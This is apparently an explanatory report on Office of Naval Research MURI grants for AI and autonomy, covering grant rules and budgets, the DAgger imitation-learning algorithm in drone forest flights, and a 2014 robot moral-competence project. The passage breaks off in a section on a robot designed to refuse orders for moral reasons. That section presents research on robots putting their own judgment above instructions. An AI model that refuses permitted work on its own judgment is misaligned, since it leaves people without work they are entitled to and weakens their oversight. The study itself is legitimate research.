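# Office of Naval Research MURI grants on AI and autonomy

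## How ONR chooses topics and teams, and what a grant pays

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) is a US defense program that pays teams of professors, usually from several universities, for about five years of basic research on a topic the government has set. It began in 1985. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Army Research Office and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research run it jointly. Each office adds its own topics to a common list and manages the resulting grants.

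The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which Congress set up in 1946, funds science for the Navy. It reports work in 50 states and 55 countries and ties with 634 colleges and universities. Many Pentagon grants for basic research go to a single professor, but MURI grants are for problems that need people from more than one field.

Those problems range widely, and proposals on machine learning, autonomy and robotics compete for the same money as proposals on seabed mud and hypersonic flow. When the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) announced its latest awards in October 2026, the past successes it cited were solid-acid fuel cells, nanoscale X-ray imaging and microcontact printing, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026).

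### The basic-research rule

Congress funds MURI from a basic research appropriation, so applied work is ineligible. The announcement for the most recent completed competition, the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program*, defines basic research as study aimed at understanding, "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". It classifies developing useful devices or improving prototypes as applied research.

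Relevance to the Pentagon's mission is still one of the selection criteria, and even the first outline of a project has to describe its potential effect on military capabilities. Applicants therefore have to argue that their research will be useful to the military without proposing to develop the technology that would use it. This distinction is hard to make in robotics, where testing a theory of how machines learn to fly usually requires building a flying machine.

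The rule also lets MURI teams mostly publish as other academics do. Pentagon policy does not restrict publication of unclassified fundamental research unless a law, regulation or executive order requires it. A rare exception covers applied work that would probably reveal the performance of military systems.

### Who sets the topics

Program officers, the staff scientists who manage each office's funding in a field, write the topics. Every topic has at least one topic chief, the program officer responsible for it, whose name and contact details appear beside the description. The fiscal 2026 list had 22 topics. Nine were ONR's, ranging from deep ocean currents to the evaluation and monitoring of large-scale generative AI. The descriptions are a frame of reference and do not limit the approaches a team may propose.

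It is less clear who approves a topic before it reaches the list. The 2026 announcement doesn't explain how the three offices arrived at the list. The best official clue is the Department of Defense's *Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) Program Review*, the notice for a two-day meeting in August 2016, which includes oversight by the Office of the Secretary of Defense among the meeting's objectives. So the Pentagon's central staff supervises the program as a whole. But the meeting reviewed projects already under way, so the notice doesn't show that the same staff approves each new topic.

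The topic chief's influence is much better documented. Besides leading the review, the chief advises applicants on budget and scope before they apply, decides whether one professor may lead several proposals, and may suggest that a team change its members. In its announcement, ONR also credits the program's success to "close management" by program officers during the research itself. This is slightly odd for a grant program, because under the legal definition of a grant, which the announcement reproduces, the government is not expected to be substantially involved in the work. The Army office can use cooperative agreements, under which substantial involvement is expected, but ONR uses only grants for this program. A program officer probably has the most control over a project before the award, when writing the topic and judging the applicants.

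### The fiscal 2026 competition, by its dates

The Office of Naval Research published the fiscal 2026 announcement on 4 March 2025, seven months before that fiscal year began. Applicants had until 18 April to send questions and until 2 May to submit a white paper. The white paper is a summary, no more than four pages long, of the research problem, the approach, the likely team, a rough cost and the potential military value.

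White papers are optional, though ONR strongly recommends them. They are meant to save professors from writing a full proposal that has little chance of winning. ONR planned to reply by 13 June, with the topic chief informally encouraging or discouraging each team. A discouraged team can apparently still submit a full proposal, since white papers aren't required.

Full proposals, with a technical part of up to 25 pages, were due on 5 September 2025. One passage of the call for proposals gives the deadline as 22 August, but the cover, the schedule and ONR's notice on Grants.gov, the federal application portal, all give 5 September. ONR expected to notify the winners in January 2026 and start the grants on 1 May. The winners were announced publicly on 29 October 2026, almost six months after the planned start, though the teams may well have heard earlier.

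The three offices together received 451 white papers and 74 full proposals and made 20 awards, according to Newsroom America. About five in six ideas went no further than the four-page white paper. Roughly 27 percent of full proposals won awards, or 4.4 percent of white papers. Three years earlier, in the fiscal 2023 competition, the Department of Defense counted 259 white papers, 90 proposals and 31 awards, a success rate of about 12 percent for white papers.

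### How reviewers judge a proposal

ONR and its partner offices judge full proposals on seven criteria:

1. the scientific and technical merit of the research;
2. its potential to advance fundamental understanding of the topic;
3. its relevance to the Defense Department's mission;
4. the qualifications and availability of the principal investigator (the professor who leads the team) and the other investigators;
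5. the adequacy of the facilities and equipment;
6. the effect of the team's dealings with related organizations, especially defense laboratories and industry;
7. the realism of the cost.

The announcement does not assign weights to these criteria. Offering to share the cost does not help a university on the last criterion. When reviewing white papers, reviewers focus on scientific merit, the potential to advance understanding, and military interest.

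The topic chief may review the white papers alone or chair a panel of government employees and experts on temporary loan to the government. Because many ideas end at this stage, a single official can have great influence over which research the program seriously considers. For full proposals, the topic chief and other government scientists first assess the technical part, and then government business staff assess the cost. Outside advisers may give expert opinions after signing confidentiality and conflict-of-interest statements, but only government personnel make the selection. The panels' findings go to senior defense officials, who recommend awards for approval by the officials authorized to make them. Reviewers can also recommend funding only part of a proposal, in which case the principal investigator and the government agree on a smaller project.

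A proposal that wins on merit must then pass a security review, which checks its key researchers for ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A university that hosts a Confucius Institute, a cultural center funded by the Chinese government, cannot receive the money, and neither can a project with a researcher in what US law calls a malign foreign talent recruitment program. In other cases the department tries to agree on a remedy, and a rejected university can challenge the decision. The Pentagon has since gone beyond reviewing individual proposals, and by October 2026 it had told 30 universities to examine their links to institutions abroad or risk losing federal money (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*).

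### Who may not receive the money

Only US universities with degree programs in science or engineering can apply, including the military's own degree-granting schools. Companies, defense laboratories, foreign organizations and federally funded research and development centers (nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government) may join a team but may not receive MURI money, directly or through a university. A partner that needs funding submits a separate proposal, which the topic chief judges by the same criteria, and the money must come from a source other than MURI.

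Foreign partners on MURI teams have often been paid by their own governments. The first competition with joint US-British topics produced two joint teams, with the British government funding the British side, according to AFCEA, a defense electronics association. Australia funded its own research teams to work with two American MURI projects in fiscal 2018, according to Executive Gov (2018). On Boston University's 2019 robot navigation team, the MURI grant funded the American universities and the Australian government paid for the Australian partners. This arrangement gives the US program more researchers at no cost to its own budget. It also means that a project's total funding can be larger than its MURI grant.

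### What a grant pays

A typical MURI grant pays up to $1.5 million a year, or $7.5 million over five years. The three offices expected to commit about $200 million to new grants in the 2025 competition and about $170 million in 2026, with each total covering all five years of the grants. The 2026 awards came to $150 million for 20 teams, an average of $7.5 million each.

If eight professors share the grant equally, each laboratory gets $187,500 a year. One University of Michigan group received $900,000 from a 2021 grant, or $180,000 a year over five years, which is close to that estimate. The laboratory has to use this money to pay its graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, any equipment and travel costs, and the university's overhead. It is enough to keep a small group working on one problem for years, but probably not enough to train a large AI model.

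Real teams divide the money less evenly, and some include far fewer than eight universities. With a grant of the same size, a professor on a two-university team could receive several times as much as one on an eight-university team.

Older MURI grants provided three years of funding with an option for two more, so the government could end a disappointing project at three years by not taking up the option. The 2016 review covered projects from the fiscal 2014 competition, which were then about two years old, so it may have informed decisions about whether to extend them. More recent releases describe the awards as five-year grants. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards* (2021), for example, lists 25 teams and $179 million, contingent on satisfactory progress and available funds, so a team still cannot count on all five years.

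### An example: the fiscal 2024 awards

In March 2024, the Department of Defense (2024) announced $221 million for 30 teams at 73 institutions. Its *FY2024 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* lists the recipients, with 14 awards under ONR, nine under the Air Force office and seven under the Army office.

ONR had nine topics that year but made 14 awards, because it funded two teams on each of five topics. The other offices funded one team on each topic. Funding two teams is attractive in basic research, where nobody knows in advance which approach will work, but it means fewer topics get any money.

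Four of ONR's 14 teams study AI or autonomy itself. Another three use AI as a tool. Two of these apply machine learning to heat transfer in boiling and condensing fluids, and the third, led by Yale, uses AI to guide the behavior of complex physical systems. The remaining seven work on subjects such as the seabed, ocean winds and heat-resistant materials. This sorting is approximate because it relies on project titles. A broad definition of AI might also include a team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studies how to predict the effects of interventions in large networks. Counting all seven teams with an AI connection, half of ONR's awards, would badly overstate how much of the money went to understanding AI.

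| Topic | Lead university and professor | Project | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and decisions in multi-agent systems | Columbia, Christos Papadimitriou | Algorithms, Learning, and Game Theory | MIT, Maryland, Carnegie Mellon, UC San Diego |
| Learning and decisions in multi-agent systems | Michigan, Vijay Subramanian | New Game Theory for New Agents | Yale, Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, Southern California, MIT, Harvard, Caltech, Cornell |
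| Problem-solving for robots in physical environments | Brown, George Konidaris | REPRISM | MIT |
| Problem-solving for robots in physical environments | Carnegie Mellon, David Held | Overcoming Unexpected Failures | UMass Amherst, MIT, Princeton, Stanford, Washington |

A multi-agent system is one in which several decision-makers affect each other's results. Learning is harder in such a system than for a machine on its own because the others may be changing their behavior at the same time. Both teams on this topic draw on game theory, the mathematics of such interdependent choices. For the robot topic, ONR asked for ideas from psychology and neuroscience about solving problems in the physical world. The Carnegie Mellon team's title suggests a practical focus on what a robot should do when something goes wrong that nobody planned for.

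If the four grants were average in size, they total about $30 million over five years. MIT is on all four teams, and Carnegie Mellon is on two. The two teams funded for each topic are therefore less independent than they seem, at least institutionally, although they may involve different MIT laboratories.

### The position at the end of 2026

The Navy's share of MURI comes from a budget line named University Research Initiatives, which also funds other programs, including grants for laboratory equipment. SIU's *FY27 Appropriations* (2026), a budget summary from Southern Illinois University, shows the line at $106.4 million in fiscal 2024 and $116.9 million in fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026, the president requested $67.3 million, an association of public universities asked for $112.7 million, the House figure was $96.6 million and the Senate figure was $69.0 million. The final agreement matched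 the Senate figure, a 41 percent cut from fiscal 2025. The Air Force's equivalent line fell by 31 percent and the Army's rose slightly.

A cut of this size matters more than usual because grants from several MURI competitions run at once. Fourteen grants at $1.5 million a year cost $21 million annually, so five groups of that size would cost $105 million, about all of the Navy's budget line in fiscal 2024. At $69 million, the line could fund a little over three such groups, with nothing left for equipment. This estimate is rough, because ONR's other competitions may well have produced fewer winners than 2024's. Unless the funding is restored, ONR will probably have to start fewer grants, make them smaller, or end some early.

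The outlook for fiscal 2027 is also discouraging. The administration requested $525.4 million for all Navy basic research, $71.1 million less than in fiscal 2026, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request*. That total does not show whether the budget line that funds MURI would be cut. SIU's table, last updated in June 2026, shows no House or Senate action yet on the defense figures.

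Universities charge grants for indirect costs, the overhead for buildings, utilities and administration. The Defense Department tried to cap these charges at 15 percent of a project's direct costs, but a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the cap in October 2025. Actual rates vary, and some expenses are exempt, but if a university charges 60 percent on all direct costs, a $187,500 share leaves about $117,000 for the research itself. At 15 percent it would leave about $163,000, and the university would have to find other money for its buildings and staff.

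Newsroom America reports how many teams and institutions won 2026 awards, but does not name them or break the awards down by office or topic. It is therefore unclear from the report whether ONR's generative AI topic produced a grant. There were 22 topics and 20 awards, so at least two topics went unfunded.

If the fiscal 2027 MURI competition followed the same calendar as the last, it would have opened in March 2026. There is no sign yet of an announcement, though a very recent one could be easy to miss. ONR has opened fiscal 2027 competitions for equipment, announced in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Department of War (DoW) Defense University Research Instrumentation*, and for early-career professors, with a deadline of 30 October 2026.

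## Learning to fly through forests: the 2009 grants and the DAgger algorithm

Around 2009, ONR began funding two related MURI projects. The first was about how machines can make good decisions with limited information, and the second was about how a small aircraft can fly fast through a forest. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University took part in both. They developed a training method called DAgger with support from the first project, then used it to steer a drone between trees with support from the second.

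### The two grants

The limited-information grant, N00014-09-1-1052, was titled *Reasoning in Reduced Information Spaces*. The "09" points to fiscal 2009, when ONR and its partner offices chose 41 teams from 152 proposals and planned to pay them $260 million over five years, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Awards $260 Million in University Research Funding* (2009). The grant's title suggests research on machines that can observe only part of their situation. *Predictive State Temporal Difference Learning* (2010), which credits the grant, fits this description because it is about estimating how good a situation is when the machine can't observe it fully.

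The flight grant paid $7.5 million over five years to a team led by Russ Tedrake of MIT. MIT News' *Flying like the birds* also names researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, New York University and Wageningen University in the Netherlands, whose fields range from bird flight to computer vision. The team planned to build an aircraft with a 24-inch wingspan that could fly through cities and forests at 5 to 15 meters per second and perch like a bird.

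ONR's target was more modest, at up to 5 meters per second. ONR's *ONR-Funded Research Takes Flight in Popular Science Article* (2012) explains the interest in birds, which show that a compact flyer with limited sensing can move safely through clutter. ONR hoped that cheap video cameras could replace laser sensors, which add cost and weight. At a Harvard field station, researchers set up tall pipes as artificial trees and studied birds and an MIT aircraft in parallel.

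The flight grant may be slightly more recent than the limited-information grant. ONR describes it as closely connected to a second flight project, under the University of Washington, which studied birds, bats and hawk moths in the wild. The University of Maryland's Clark School (2010) announced its part in that second project in July 2010. The Washington team competed on a topic that called for "provably-safe" control of drones around complex terrain, according to the Institute for Systems Research's *Horiuchi, Baras, Humbert participating in Department of Defense MURI projects*.

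An early result of Tedrake's project was that flight through a forest has a critical speed, above which a collision becomes very likely and below which the risk drops sharply. *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest* (2012), probably the paper behind ONR's description of this result, gives upper and lower bounds on this speed for different tree densities and compares them with computer experiments. The Carnegie Mellon group used imitation learning to teach a drone which way to turn.

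### Why copying an expert goes wrong

Imitation learning trains a machine to copy an expert by learning a policy, a rule that turns what the machine observes into an action. The simplest version learns from labeled examples, as a spam filter does. A pilot flies the drone while a computer stores each camera image with the pilot's command at that moment, and a learning algorithm then finds a policy that predicts the commands from the images.

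A drone's mistakes change what its camera will show next, unlike a spam filter's, which don't affect which emails arrive. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes how this happens in a forest. A good pilot turns away from trees early, so most of the training images show a clear path with trees off to the side. When the trained policy makes a small error, the drone drifts toward a trunk, getting closer than the pilot ever did. It now needs a hard turn, but the training data contain none.

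More demonstrations of the same kind don't help much, because a good pilot keeps avoiding the situations the policy needs to learn to recover from.

### How DAgger works

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed letting the learner make its mistakes and asking the expert what it should have done. DAgger is short for Dataset Aggregation, and it works as follows:

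1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. The current policy performs the task, and the computer records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the correct action.
4. The algorithm adds the labeled situations to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. It trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

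After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns whichever policy did best in validation. In one version, the expert controls some of the steps while the computer collects data. This can help at the start, when a bad policy might spend most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach. The expert's share of the steps then has to shrink toward zero.

The first tests were on video games. In a kart-racing game, a policy that learned only from a human's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and never after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which randomly mixes several policies, it still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a policy that only copied the expert's demonstrations often left Mario stuck against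 an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations contained no examples of getting unstuck.

### The two error bounds

Suppose that a task lasts T steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1. For plain copying, let ε be the policy's error rate, meaning how often it picks a different action from the expert's, measured in the situations that the expert encounters. Then:

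cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The policy has T chances to make a first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. After that mistake it may be in unfamiliar states and incur the full cost on every remaining step, of which there can be almost T. Multiplying the number of chances, the probability and the number of remaining steps gives a bound of T²ε on the extra cost. The bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

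The bound for DAgger is:

cost of DAgger's policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε′ + a constant

u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. ε′ is the error rate of the best single policy available, measured over the situations that the successive learners reached. Both error rates can be any training loss that is at least as large as the rate of mistakes. The constant does not grow with T.

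This bound also requires the training loss to be bounded and strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and any share of control the expert keeps must shrink exponentially. The simple form of the bound also assumes unlimited sample runs in each round. With a finite number, Ross and colleagues prove a similar bound that holds with high probability, but the number of rounds in that proof grows with the square of uT. Both bounds apply to some policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last one.

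For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the bound on the extra cost of plain copying is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This bound is uninformative, since no step can cost more than 1 and the total therefore can't exceed 100 anyway. For DAgger, if recovering from a mistake costs at most 1, the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, plus the constant. If the task were twice as long, the bounds would be 400 for plain copying and 2, plus the constant, for DAgger.

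Plain copying usually does better than its bound. The DAgger paper cites a sequence-prediction problem in which each prediction depends on the one before. For a policy that was right 99 percent of the time in training, the formula for that problem gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, which is far below the bound of 100 but still a lot for such an accurate policy.

The example somewhat favors DAgger because it uses 1 percent for both error rates. In practice ε′ may well be higher than ε, since one simple policy has to handle both the situations the expert reaches and those that earlier learners' mistakes led to. The value of u matters even more. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, as when a drone is about to hit a tree, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is then no better than plain copying's.

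### The forest flights

For the forest experiments, Ross and colleagues used a Parrot ARDrone, a cheap commercial quadcopter that weighs 420 grams and is about 30 centimeters across. It sent images from its front camera over WiFi to a separate computer, which returned commands about ten times a second. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed and altitude, so the policy controlled only how fast it moved left or right. The policy computed this speed as a weighted sum of several thousand numbers, most of them measurements of edges, texture and apparent motion in the image.

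After the first demonstrations, the drone followed its own policy while the pilot moved a joystick to indicate what it should be doing. The computer recorded these commands, but the drone did not act on them. Without feedback from the drone, the pilot tended to turn too sharply, so the researchers added a line to the video to show roughly where each command would lead. They also let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed, because the pilot reacted too late when labeling live.

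Training departed from the textbook algorithm only in that the pilot could take over or force a landing to avoid a crash, so the data left out many of the most dangerous situations. The guarantee still holds if it is possible to learn a policy that stays within the safe region, but the experiment was largely meant to find out whether that is possible in a dense forest.

In an indoor test, the drone flew at 0.35 meters per second and avoided fake trees in all 11 arrangements after three rounds of training. The researchers then flew it on a light tether in a park and in a dense forest, with three rounds of training in each place.

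| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | One per 12 × 12 m | One per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | About 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Training data | 1 km of flight | 1.2 km of flight |
| Further tests of the final policy | 800 m | 400 m |
| Average distance per failure | About 50 m | About 40 m |
| The same, without failures due to narrow view, branches or leaves | About 120 m | About 120 m |
| Human pilot | Over 220 m with no failure | About 80 m per failure |

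The paper's headline figures are 3.4 kilometers of flight and more than 680 trees avoided. The distance includes both training and test flights, and the final policies flew only 1.2 kilometers of it. In the dense forest, the drone averaged 40 meters, or about 27 seconds, per failure. This was half the pilot's distance, a respectable result for a controller that computes a weighted sum, though the drone used in the dense forest was a newer model with a better camera.

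In the park, 31.7 percent of failures involved obstacles that were hard to see, such as branches and leaves, 29.3 percent came from the camera's narrow field of view, and the remaining 39 percent involved tree trunks and other objects. In a typical narrow-view failure, the drone turned away from one tree, a second tree came into view, and the drone turned back and hit the first one sideways. The policy had no memory of trees that had left the picture. DAgger can't fix this by adding data, because the image at the critical moment doesn't show the first tree.

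The final policy also flew 100 meters, the limit of the drone's radio range, without a crash in a separate, slightly denser area. This was encouraging but not strong evidence that the method would work elsewhere. A follow-up, *Learning Transferable Policies for Monocular Reactive MAV Control* (2016), acknowledges that the approach copes only with minor changes and does not carry over easily to new environments. Another follow-up, *Vision and Learning for Deliberative Monocular Cluttered Flight* (2014), criticizes purely reactive control as short-sighted. Its drone estimates depth from a single camera, compares a set of possible paths and follows the best one.

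Tedrake's group at MIT flew much faster without DAgger. In *High-Speed Autonomous Obstacle Avoidance with Pushbroom Stereo*, Barry, Florence and Tedrake describe a 664-gram airplane with two cameras that detects obstacles at only one distance ahead and keeps track of them as it moves forward. This saves enough computation to process 120 frames a second on board. When an obstacle is in the way, the airplane chooses from a small library of maneuvers. Most tests used only seven, two of which came from recordings of manual flight.

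It succeeded in 16 of 26 flights near obstacles, at an average of 12.1 meters per second. It passed every test with artificial poles or a pair of trees, but only 8 of 18 with many trees. Vision errors caused five of the ten failures, and control errors caused the other five. It met the project's original speed target, but not reliably in forest-like conditions.

### The same idea in language models

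Language models face a problem similar to the drone's. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in the training data. The DAgger paper includes a small early example of this problem, a program that reads handwritten words letter by letter and uses each guess to help with the next. It got 83.6 percent of letters right when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5 percent when trained with DAgger.

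In on-policy distillation, a current method for training language models, a smaller model writes its own answers and a larger model scores them token by token. Training then moves the smaller model toward the choices the larger one would have made. The larger model does the pilot's job automatically. Unlike DAgger, the method usually trains on fresh answers rather than keeping a growing collection.

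### What the grants can take credit for

The links between the results and the two grants vary in strength:

| Result | Evidence of MURI funding |
|---|---|
| DAgger | Ross and colleagues credit the limited-information grant by number, along with a Canadian research council |
| Learning with partial observation | *Predictive State Temporal Difference Learning* credits the same grant, along with the US National Science Foundation |
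| Forest drone | Ross and colleagues credit "ONR through BIRD MURI", with no number; an Austrian foundation supported one author's visit |
| Critical speed in forests | The Office of Naval Research attributes a matching result to the flight project |
| Fast MIT airplane | MIT News' *New aircraft capable of fast, accurate and repeatable flight* places earlier aircraft work by the same group in the flight project |

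"BIRD MURI" is almost certainly the flight grant, because the forest paper's two senior authors, Andrew Bagnell and Martial Hebert, were both on Tedrake's team. It is less clear whether the grant paid for all of the MIT airplane's flights. The paper on the airplane cites work from 2016, when the grant's five years were probably over, so other money may have paid for the later flights.

An acknowledgment is good evidence that a grant supported some of the people or work behind a paper, but it doesn't show how much of the cost the grant covered or whether the work would have happened without it. DAgger's two funders may have paid for different people, or for different months of the same person's time. Ross and Bagnell had already analyzed the problem of compounding errors and published two partial solutions, so they might well have developed DAgger with other funding.

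ONR has a stronger claim to credit for the forest flights, since the grant's stated purpose was flying through forests. But the flights are weak evidence for the value of large teams from several fields, which MURI exists to fund. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, and the paper's main use of bird biology is a remark that pigeons have a much wider field of view than the drone. A smaller grant to one university could probably have paid for the same experiment.

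Researchers can also fail to mention a grant that did help. Belanich, Buckley and colleagues (2014), in *DoD's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) Program*, warn that documentation and acknowledgment of MURI funding are inconsistent. They reviewed the program under contract to the Pentagon's basic research office at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that works mainly for the government. By their count, an average MURI grant produces about 40 peer-reviewed papers, which together collect more than 1,000 citations. About a quarter of grants lead to patents, averaging four each. They put the size of a grant at $1.4 million a year, so 40 papers over five years cost about $175,000 each.

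Belanich and colleagues conclude that the program regularly produces significant breakthroughs, and cite 25 projects as evidence. But they chose those projects from more than 600 for their success, so the examples show what MURI can achieve at its best and are little guide to a typical grant. Neither the flight grant nor the limited-information grant is among them. The averages cover more of the program, but they can't show whether the money achieved more than it would have in ordinary grants to single professors. Testing that would require comparing MURI recipients with similar researchers who did not get a MURI grant, such as the teams that narrowly lost.

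## Moral competence in robots: the 2014 grant to Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer

In 2014, ONR began funding a team led by Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, to study whether robots could have a sense of right and wrong. In the forest project, a pilot could show the drone which way to turn, but there is no undisputed expert on moral decisions. Part of Scheutz's team therefore studied what people expect of each other and of machines, while the rest tried to program those expectations into robots.

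### The award and ONR's reasons

Tucker (2014), in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, reported that ONR would pay $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Yale and Georgetown. The grant almost certainly came from the Office of Naval Research's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* for fiscal 2013. Its last topic, Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition, allowed up to $1.5 million a year for five years, which adds up to the same amount, and no more than six funded professors. The topic chief, Paul Bello, also became the grant's program officer. The project is missing from the fiscal 2014 winners in the Department of Defense's *DOD to Award $167 Million in Research Funding* (2014), which fits an award from the previous competition. Like other MURI grants of that period, it could have ended after three years, so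 the team was not guaranteed the full amount.

Scheutz, the principal investigator, ran the laboratory that developed the robots' control software. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown, studied moral competence in people and planned to test the resulting robots on them. Selmer Bringsjord, who headed the cognitive science department at Rensselaer, worked on translating moral theory into formal logic. Joshua Knobe of Yale and John Mikhail of Georgetown served only as consultants, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014).

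In its call, ONR asked for machines that could use moral common sense when rules, such as the rules of war, do not determine what to do. It required a proof-of-concept demonstration and suggested shipboard damage control or casualty evacuation. ONR also wanted to know whether people would put more trust in a machine that explained itself and varied somewhat in its judgments, as people do, than in one that followed a strict calculation or a fixed set of rules.

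Bello told Tucker that military researchers were trying to catch up with technology such as self-driving cars and did not want to be unprepared where lives were at stake. He expected most uses to be in first response, search and rescue, and medicine, but would not rule out robots in combat zones. In his slides for a talk, *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, Bello described the research as a direct response to a new Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, but argued that targeting should not be the focus of the discussion. The two accounts are compatible, but the slides tie the project's origin much more closely to weapons. Bello complained that existing systems encoded regulations, rules of engagement and the laws of war one problem at a time, and had nothing like general moral competence.

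### What the team meant by moral competence

Scheutz roughly defined moral competence as the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the laws and conventions on which people tend to agree. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015), which credits the grant by number (N00014-14-1-0144), divides this competence into five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral judgment, moral decision and action, and moral communication. Their earlier version, in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), had four elements, with the vocabulary included in the norms.

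Norms come first because everything else depends on them. People apply different norms in an office than in a bathroom, adjust them when they enter a new culture, and rank them differently by situation. The vocabulary covers norms, violations of them, and responses such as blame or forgiveness. Communication includes justifying one's own behavior and criticizing others', with the right amount of feeling. A robot that coldly announced that a man deserved significant blame for hitting a child could upset its listener, even if its judgment was correct.

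Moral judgment involves inferring intent as well as detecting a broken rule. About 75 percent of people think that a woman who takes a T-shirt out of a store without paying does so intentionally. The act looks clearly intentional if they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, but accidental if they learn that she forgot to take it off before leaving the fitting room. A robot would have to start with a similar suspicion and revise it in the same way. It could also have only some of the five elements. For example, people might trust a robot that detects violations to work as a security monitor long before they would let it make moral decisions.

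Noel Sharkey, a robotics expert and critic of armed drones, told Tucker that the project would not produce a moral robot. He said a moral agent has to understand others and know what it means to suffer. In his view, a robot given rules of ethics would not care about them and would just follow its designer's idea of ethics.

Malle and Scheutz answer this kind of objection by distinguishing moral competence from moral agency. Philosophers have proposed consciousness, free will and even a soul as conditions for agency, and these raise more questions than they settle. LaChat, an earlier writer, held that a moral robot would have to feel other people's pain. Malle and Scheutz reply that the feeling can't be what matters most, since we think something has gone wrong when a person feels others' pain and acts immorally anyway. If a robot reduced suffering by paying careful attention to people's states,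 few would insist that it was not acting morally. They treat free will similarly, arguing that most people mean little more by it than the capacity to choose and act without much obstruction.

This is a good answer if the goal is a robot that people can work with, but it does not address Sharkey's point about designers. Someone still has to decide which norms to give the robot, and a competent robot could apply bad norms as reliably as good ones. Malle and Scheutz acknowledge that their framework lists what ordinary people expect of each other and does not determine what "true" moral competence is. Sharkey did not object to using such a system to schedule help for wounded soldiers, but he feared that the military would extend it to weapons that decide whom to kill.

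In an interview with Brown University (2014), Malle argued for going ahead because robots with no grasp of norms would be worse. He gave the example of a robot caring for someone's sick mother when she urgently needs pain medication and the doctor can't be reached. Without a grasp of norms, the robot would have no way to decide whether to give her the medication.

### Whom people blame

Copying human norms into a robot makes sense only if people hold robots to the same norms. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, tested this with a moral dilemma in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the dilemma, four people will die unless the main character, either a human or a robot, takes an action that sacrifices one other person.

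Participants more strongly expected the robot than the human to sacrifice one person to save several others. When the robot did not, they blamed it more than they blamed a human who made the same choice. They generally thought the human was permitted to make the sacrifice, yet they blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing. A robot programmed with a simple list of permitted actions could therefore still act in ways that people blame.

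These experiments were fairly small. If each participant judged one character making one choice, there were about 79 people for each of the four combinations, spread over two studies. But *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) reported the same pattern in three further studies, with more blame for robots that did nothing than for robots that acted, and the reverse for humans. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found greater blame, in both the United States and Japan, for robots that failed to intervene, although participants in the two countries differed somewhat in how far they treated robots as moral agents. All of these studies share two authors, so a repeat of the dilemma by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence than another from the team. Outside the team, *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reported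 experiments on blame, motivated by the expectation that people will eventually want or need to blame AI systems.

One objection is that people's reactions to a story do not establish what a robot should do. Participants may blame the robot for not acting because they think machines ought to calculate, or because they sympathize with a human in a terrible position but not with a machine. Neither reason would show that the robot chose wrongly. Scheutz and Malle defend the research on narrower grounds. A self-driving car may some day have to choose among options that all harm someone, and they think it is important to find out what ordinary people would expect of it and accept.

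The experiments are useful on those terms. They suggest that people could blame a robot more than a human for the same action. It would be a mistake to treat them as a source of moral truth, and some of the team evidently agreed. In 2016 Scheutz and Thomas Arnold, another author of the blame study, published a paper that favored accountable design over the "moral Turing test", which would judge a machine by whether its moral answers pass for a person's.

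The project's web page, the Tufts HRI Lab's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*, lists the blame study among its publications. The listing is weaker evidence that the grant funded the study than an acknowledgment in the paper would be, because the page also lists papers from 2011 and 2012, before the grant existed.

### A robot that refuses an order

A robot with norms will sometimes have to turn down an instruction. Robots could already do this when they didn't know how to carry out an order or were physically unable to. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, wanted a robot that could refuse for moral and social reasons as well. They list five conditions that an order must meet before the robot accepts it:

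1. the robot knows how to do it;
2. the robot is physically able to do it;
3. the robot can do it now, given its other goals;
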